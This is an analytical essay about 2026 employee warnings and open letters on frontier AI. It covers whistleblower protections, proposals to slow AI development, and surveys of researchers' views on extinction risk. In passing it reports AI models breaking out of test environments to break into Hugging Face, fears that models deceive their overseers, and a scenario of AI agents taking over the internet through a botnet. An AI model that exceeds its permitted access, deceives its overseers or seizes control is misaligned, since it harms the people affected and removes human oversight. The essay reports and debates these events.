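In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could forfeit shares that had already vested. Employees were also not allowed to mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

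Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

Two weeks later, on 4 June, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that governments did not oversee AI companies effectively, which left employees among the few people who could hold them to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

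- not to impose or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by taking away money they have earned;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let current and former employees raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

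The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed and might then publish details that helped a competitor or a hacker. But a company that refused the request could ignore a complaint indefinitely and still punish the employee who made it public.

Five of the 13 signatories still worked at the companies. Four were OpenAI employees who withheld their names, and the fifth was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

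### What the law protects

By late 2026 some employees had legal protection that the signatories of 2024 had lacked.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and certain people inside the company |
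| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company and public authorities, and the public in limited cases |
| US securities law | Mainly people who report to the financial regulator, and employees of listed companies | Breaches such as misleading investors | The regulator and, for employees of listed companies, some others |

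California's act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must give employees covered by the act an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and keep them informed about what happens next. But the act probably doesn't cover an engineer on an ordinary product team who notices something alarming.

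*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff gained further protection under securities law on 19 November 2026, when the company's shares began trading after the largest initial public offering on record. This protection helps employees who think Anthropic has deceived its shareholders, but does little for those who think it has been honest about doing something dangerous.

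The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect more people across the country. None of the laws in the table gives employees a general right to tell the press that their company is moving too fast. Hinton's warning and most public warnings from employees since then have been of this kind.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Pacing means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI advances, without necessarily stopping it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text, which makes its case in four steps:

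1. AI could make the future dramatically better, but nobody can guarantee this.
2. The leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research. Nobody knows how much faster progress would then become, but there is a real risk of it outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results.
3. Companies, governments and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.
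4. Competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world has no technical or political means of slowing everyone together.

The signatories' only request was for the US government to "support an international effort" to develop such means for automated AI development. They did not mention extinction, ask anyone to slow down yet, say when a slowdown should begin, or describe the tools they had in mind.

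Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes Altman's remark that OpenAI helped shape the wording. OpenAI endorsed the statement, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough. Anthropic supported it without that qualification. The companies' support sets the statement well apart from the 2024 letter, whose signatories demanded that their employers change.

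In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day of its release. It had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. While 867 people gave a name, 267, almost a quarter, were anonymous, even though two of the main employers supported the statement. Some may have wanted to avoid attention online, but the anonymity suggests that a company's approval doesn't remove every reason for silence. Readers can look up named signatories but have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. One OpenAI employee, known online as "roon", said that he had signed with his real name and the organisers had preferred the pseudonym.

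The list kept growing, and Willison, a software developer, recorded 1,324 signatures within days. Mowshowitz relays a calculation by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with each company's number of staff on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
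| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

About 96 per cent of the staff had not signed. Many of them work in sales or administration, and others may not have heard about the statement in time or may have disagreed with it. The figures don't show how many fall into each group. Senior researchers were much better represented. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, as did Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's company was conspicuously absent.

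The 70 people who left comments disagreed about what they wanted. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought companies had to slow down together "to survive". His colleague Micah Carroll wanted to prepare for a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google believed deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company, mainly wanted people to recognize together that they needed to coordinate. He hoped companies would voluntarily design the mechanisms for coordination before the government became involved.

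Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signatories had been too gentle. He dismissed the phrase "To realize AI's potential" because it assumed that AI was basically good and needed only a little extra care. He thought "address emerging risks" was the strongest of the three reasons for buying time, but ambiguous. He expected readers to take it to mean recent failures such as the escape from OpenAI's test environment, while many signatories meant AI systems that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz, who supported the statement, agreed that the wording was ambiguous and thought this was deliberate, because it let more people sign. Open letters often make weaker demands to attract more signatures, but doing so did more harm here because the public values employees for knowing what outsiders don't, and this wording concealed how worried some of them were.

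### A resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was among the named signatories. In early September he resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. Evan Hubinger, who led some of Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment), publicly agreed with him. Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent and stayed in his job.

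Coxon told *Wired* that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had helped persuade him to speak out, but that the problem was broader. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show that they are right. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had generally been security failures, and that better security practice might be a more attainable place to start. He accepted that alignment looked much harder than his own work, and declined to predict the future.

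Anthropic's explanation supports both sides. In July, the company described three break-ins by its models mainly as operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, it focused on alignment. Poorly prepared tests had given the models internet access, but the models used it because of their biased reasoning and recklessness.

Since resigning, Coxon can speak more freely than Hubinger, but he no longer sees new models or test results, and his inside knowledge will soon be out of date because the field moves so fast. Other people from AI companies have given video testimonies under the title From Inside. At the end of November, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) still described a stream of warnings from employees, some of whom feared that models were learning to trick the people overseeing them.

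### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, the head of the company he had left called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could lead to the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

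He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. AI models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. In 2026 they could do both, and researchers had plenty to learn from them. He wrote that if a slowdown gave researchers even one or two more years, they could greatly reduce the risk. This makes sense for alignment research, but the signatories of the pause letter had also wanted time to write safety rules and set up audits, which did not depend on more capable models.

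Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators much the same access as its employees, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, with help from governments because competition law might forbid such an agreement. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately.

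Altman agreed that day and promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he added a day later that companies could begin without new laws or an exemption from competition law. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI, questioned Amodei's motives. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that his company had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

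In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race made the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Whatever Amodei's motives, the company in the lead has less to lose than its rivals if everyone slows down equally.

The US government had shown that it could hold back individual companies. Nolan reports that earlier in the summer Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay part of a release. But Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a general slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* treated Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back.

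The US government did take smaller steps that month. It agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and it encouraged companies in the voluntary White House accord to adopt measures similar to Amodei's evaluators. Neither step limits how fast anyone develops AI.

### What Anthropic and its rivals did next

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic was slowing down unilaterally. It had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued.

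Anthropic also began testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable successors. Staff may still use the model for safety and security research during the wait. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur also reports that it had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models.

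Amodei still considered a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed five principles for a law covering the leading companies:

- They would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and officials could block dangerous ones.
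- Independent evaluators would work inside each company.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and officials could extend this.
- Officials could stop the training or use of a model if its safety and security had not kept up with its capabilities.

These proposals would replace Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait with a much longer compulsory one for everyone. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and ban superintelligence permanently. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, asked who would control the officials with the power to switch models off, and expected large companies to shape the rules in their favour.

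Other companies' records were mixed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks that summer and halted the rollout of a successor in September. But InfoCom points out that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing frontier models during the autumn, and that Anthropic's latest had come out earlier in November. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post hostile to Amodei.

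### Can a public statement change the race?

Pacing the Frontier describes a collective-action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Axios compared it to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Suppose there are two companies, and we score each possible result for one of them from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
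|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

The company does better by racing whether its rival slows down (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by slowing down. A public statement doesn't change these payoffs, so each company can sincerely say that everyone should slow down and still race.

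But the scores may be wrong. A company that believes an uncontrolled race could kill everyone, including its own staff, might prefer slowing down together to winning. In that case the 3 and the 4 swap places. The company does best by slowing down if its rival does, and races only if it expects the rival to race. The main obstacle is then a lack of trust, and a statement can help by showing each company that the others also want to slow down, which is the shared awareness Schulman hoped for.

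Outsiders cannot easily tell the two kinds of company apart, because both would sign the same statement. Embedded evaluators could help by checking whether a company was keeping its promise. Fines or a ban on unsafe training would discourage both kinds from racing.

The events of 2026 provide a little evidence. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, so the pause was probably due more to the break-in than to the statement. He made his promise about evaluators within hours of Amodei's essay and referred to the essay directly, so that promise is a clearer case of one company's public commitment influencing another. However, letting in evaluators would hurt a company far less than falling behind.

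Anthropic's delay is a better test because the company acted alone and, according to Amodei, no particular incident forced it to. He called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by about 5 per cent that day, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, linked to the news. So a leading company can slow down a little without investors immediately punishing it, at least when it has just raised $81 billion.

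Six weeks is still a short delay, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have started in November. No major rival had announced a matching delay by the end of that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the underlying strategy of leading the industry to improve everyone's standards, because a company that stays in front also pushes its rivals to go faster. Anthropic will face a harder decision if it is still dissatisfied with its safety work in January and another company has overtaken it.

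## Whether the public voices speak for AI researchers

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that those building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some other insiders' estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent, without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence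 Could Kill Humans*.

Reporters sometimes made these figures more alarming. Evan Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10 per cent "within the next decade", or by 2036. In the summary above its article, the Los Angeles Times wrote "this decade", which ends in about four years.

All these people chose to speak, and many of them work on AI safety. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers of the From Inside interviews admit that they recruited through their own contacts and that their sample is not representative. Finding out what the rest of the field thinks requires asking researchers who have not volunteered an opinion.

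### Two surveys that seem to disagree

AI Impacts, a small research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The team contacted researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) responded. Each respondent received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

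| What would cause it | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The means are higher because some people gave very high probabilities. Depending on the question, between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

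AI Impacts carried out its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, or 10 per cent, of which it analysed 1,580. The median for the first question had doubled to 10 per cent. Across all three versions, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. But a quarter of them put it at 1 per cent or less, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

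For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers with papers in a large online archive to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent). Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk.

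O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to public debate, which they think a few powerful voices dominate. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in the title of her own article, answering the question *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". This doesn't follow, since people can be concerned about a threat that isn't their greatest worry.

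The 3.4 per cent for existential risk also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0 per cent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 per cent) and human disempowerment (1.0 per cent) separately. Adding these to existential risk gives 12 per cent, which is probably too high because one answer could fall into up to three categories and some people who mentioned control may have had smaller failures in mind. But a category that included every kind of lost control would have been closer to the top of the list.

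### How both results can be true

A researcher who studies how false stories spread online might be almost certain that AI-generated misinformation is already damaging elections. She might also think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will eventually cause extinction or something comparable, but expect this to be decades away and not know what she could do about it. She could honestly answer "10 per cent" to AI Impacts and "misinformation" to the UCL team.

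A whole group can answer in the same way. Nobody asked the same researchers both questions, but this imaginary group of 100 would reproduce both results.

| | Existential risk is the greatest worry | Something else is the greatest worry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the chance at 10% or more | 3 | 48 | 51 |
| Puts the chance below 10% | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Something similar happened in a study of 272 experts in late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning in between. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed. But when the same experts named their top three concerns, even the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8 per cent of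 the lists, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. People who have many serious worries will spread their votes. (A catastrophe in this study could mean a financial loss of $100 billion, so these figures say little about extinction.)

AI Impacts' respondents were also very worried about less extreme harms. Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86 per cent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion (79 per cent). Misinformation was also near the top of the UCL list.

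It still seems odd that the imaginary researcher would worry more about fake news than about a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying, which amounts to about 800 million expected deaths. She may care more about harms she can do something about, or she may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment rather than extinction. Or perhaps she isn't very sure of the 10 per cent, and chose a round number because she had to put one on the form.

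### How far to trust the numbers

The answers to AI Impacts' first two questions suggest that many researchers' estimates aren't firm. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause human extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other rare events.

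AI researchers aren't trained forecasters either, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. In 2023, researchers thought it would take about 22 years before AI had an even chance of being able to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026, OpenAI published several hundred mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. Mathematicians still have to check many of them, but 22 years already looks far too long. Researchers could also be wrong about the risk of extinction, either by underestimating it or by overestimating it.

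Low response rates are another problem, because people who feel strongly about a subject may be more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read AI Impacts' questions and declined to take part. He argued that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. If many sceptics did the same, the results would overstate how worried the field is.

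AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this criticism. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents, so people had a reason to answer whatever their views. About 95 per cent of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impact of machines smarter than humans also had a median of 5 per cent. They are unlikely to have joined to spread alarm, so it is hard to believe that committed activists produced the result. However, the 85 per cent who didn't respond may have been less worried.

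O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL had a lower response rate. They report 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4 per cent, which matches the number of responses the UCL team analysed. The team did not pay respondents, and it expects that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

Each team's questions reflect its own interests. AI Impacts has long studied existential risk and asked for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL study how society can shape technology, and wrote that they began with an interest in "democratising AI research". They argue that asking for probabilities hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. That criticism is fair, but asking researchers for their single greatest worry also hides a lot, including their other worries.

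Neither survey is strong evidence of what people at the companies building frontier AI think. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts survey probably had too few people from the leading companies because these companies now publish less. Both surveys also took place before the break-ins of summer 2026.

More recent polls are too small to fill the gap. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same survey, and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Even if the sample were random, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so a small majority in the poll could be a minority in the field. And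 researchers who answer a news site's questions during a public row about AI are unlikely to be a random sample.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a much larger group what rate of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. Opinion may well have changed since then, but we can't measure the change with a poll that asked 103 people a different question.

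The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 per cent. Others thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number. With only 50 people, the survey is useful mainly for showing the range of opinion, which resembles the range in the larger surveys.

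The surveys support part of what Coxon said. Concern about extinction extends well beyond a few insiders, and about half the researchers who answered AI Impacts consider the risk far from negligible. But they were mostly estimating the probability of extinction or disempowerment at any time in the future. Hubinger and Hinton gave a similar number for extinction alone within ten years, which is a much stronger claim. No large survey shows that most AI researchers agree with them.

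Most researchers also expect AI to do more good than harm. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Many researchers therefore belong in both of the groups that newspapers tend to sort them into, "doomers" and optimists.

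### Interviews about automated research

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at companies building frontier AI, and nine were at universities. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

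Most interviewees expected AI tools to first help programmers work faster, then take over parts of research projects, and finally run whole projects. One professor thought that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means". Interviewees disagreed about when automation would happen and how fast progress would become. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

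In these interviews, company researchers were closer than academics to the most advanced systems and took an intelligence explosion more seriously. The UCL team had expected the people closest to a technology to be the most uncertain about it. The company researchers may have seen evidence that academics hadn't. They may also have chosen to work at those companies because they already expected rapid progress.

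Many interviewees expected companies to keep their best research systems for themselves, where they would be more valuable than as products. Field and colleagues put the number at 17 of 25 in their abstract, but their results section puts it at half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. The difference may be partly because they used an AI model to sort the interviewees' positions. As reasons for keeping systems in-house, twelve interviewees mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors and ten mentioned the shortage of computing power. But ten thought companies would have to release their systems to earn money and satisfy investors.

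These 25 interviewees can't represent the whole field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion". They recruited ten of the 25 through other interviewees and their own professional contacts. They describe their interviewees as leading researchers, but five were doctoral students. David Krueger, one of the interviewers, had suggested the one-sentence format of the Statement on AI Risk. People who study automated research would naturally consider it important, so the agreement among 20 of the 25 is less informative than the interviewees' disagreements.

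### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Within days, the paper's listed authors published a reply saying that the letter's writers were worrying about imaginary powerful minds while companies exploited workers, took people's data and concentrated power in a few hands. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, has also argued that talk of future catastrophe diverts attention from harms already under way. On this view, politicians who spend time on extinction have less time for biased software and low-paid data workers.

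Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to suit the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then rated how worried they were about different risks.

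Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants started out much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and remained so after seeing the headlines. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for immediate harms.

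But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought shortly after reading headlines, and many critics are more concerned about institutions, which have limited time and money. The International AI Safety Report, for example, narrowed its scope in 2026 and left bias and privacy to other bodies. So people can stop working on one kind of harm to study another, even if newspaper readers can worry about both.

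Many measures, such as independent testing, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers, are also as useful to someone worried about discrimination as to someone worried about extinction. Bender and her co-authors asked for transparency and accountability too, so they and the signatories of the pause letter agreed more on remedies than their dispute suggested.

### Are the warnings advertising?

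When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Investors may conclude that the company is about to build something enormously valuable, and customers may conclude that its current model must be very good. Critics already suspected OpenAI of promoting its model this way when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind accepted in her From Inside interview that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

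Coxon said his warning was "not a marketing stunt". According to International Business Times, he told readers that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. Nobody outside those conversations can check this, but if he is right, executives are publicly understating the danger they see, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing.

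The better reply is that many of the people giving warnings have nothing to sell. Coxon left before his shares vested, and Hinton had already left Google. The mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society had no significant involvement with AI companies. Most respondents to the UCL survey worked outside industry, and the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation found that researchers thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits. Marketing can't easily explain why academics with no stake in the companies share some of the same concerns.

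The suspicion is more reasonable when the warning comes from a company, especially if the company offers no evidence outsiders can examine. A chief executive can sincerely fear a technology and also know that talking about its power pleases investors. Outsiders who can get the test results don't need to work out which motive is stronger.

### Rules that favour large companies

In May 2023, two weeks before he signed the Statement on AI Risk, Sam Altman suggested to the US Senate that a government agency license the most capable AI models. OpenAI could afford the lawyers, security staff and expensive tests that a licence can require, but a small competitor or a university might not be able to. That October, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, which happens when an industry shapes rules to serve itself. He feared that such rules would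 end the free release of AI models and leave a few companies in control of the technology.

Many AI researchers share the worry about control, though not necessarily the accusation. O'Donovan and colleagues found that a majority thought industry had too much influence over research priorities, and that most wanted advanced models to be open source. Concentration of power was also among the concerns that Field and colleagues' interviewees raised most often.

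A 2024 California bill provided a partial test of whether the warnings were a plan to obtain rules that protected large companies. The bill set safety duties for developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. If the warnings had been such a plan, three of the largest companies would hardly have fought a bill that applied mainly to them. Lawmakers can also write thresholds that leave small companies out, as this bill did.

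One bill doesn't settle the matter, because companies can oppose a strict law and still benefit from a weaker one they helped write. The details matter most, including who sets the tests, who pays for them and whether someone can release a model for others to modify. Anthropic had a say in these details when Amodei proposed his principles for a law in November 2026. Lawmakers can use a company's technical knowledge without letting it choose the thresholds.

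### Who counts as an expert

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors studied how people come to be seen as authorities on AI safety. Their ethnography, a study of a group's practices and shared beliefs, covered online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They described an "epistemic community", whose members largely agree on which questions matter and what counts as good evidence. They traced many of its ideas to longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

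These activities reinforce one another. A student might discover the subject on a forum, follow advice to make it a career, win a prize for an essay and then get a job at an organisation with the same funders. By the time a reporter or official needs an expert, the student has the right publications and contacts. Someone who studies how welfare offices use software may know more about how AI harms people today but never be noticed by that official. Ahmed and co-authors argue that members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives them a lasting influence on public debate.

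Tight networks are common in new fields, and a community with shared funders can still be right. The AI Impacts results also show that concern isn't confined to this community. The community may have decided that researchers should be asked about extinction, but the researchers gave their own answers. AI Impacts points out that only 10 per cent of the 2023 respondents said the social impact of machines smarter than humans had been a particular interest of theirs.

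It is hard to define expertise without deciding the argument in advance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts. More than three-quarters agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and those who knew the least about AI safety were also the least concerned. They may be less concerned because they haven't read the arguments, but it could equally be that they found the arguments silly and so had little reason to keep reading. Counting only people familiar with the safety literature as experts would therefore exclude many sceptics because of their scepticism.

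A panel can avoid some of this by including people with different expertise. An engineer can judge whether a model is likely to escape from a test, but someone else may be a better judge of how an army or a hospital would use it. These experts would also have to help choose the questions, or they would only be answering ones the AI safety community had already chosen.

### The sceptics' current positions

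Yann LeCun has been the best-known sceptic among the inventors of modern AI. In October 2024 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "complete B.S." He argues that large language models lack a proper understanding of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of AI. After the break-ins of 2026, he still saw mainly engineering failures and no sign of existential risk.

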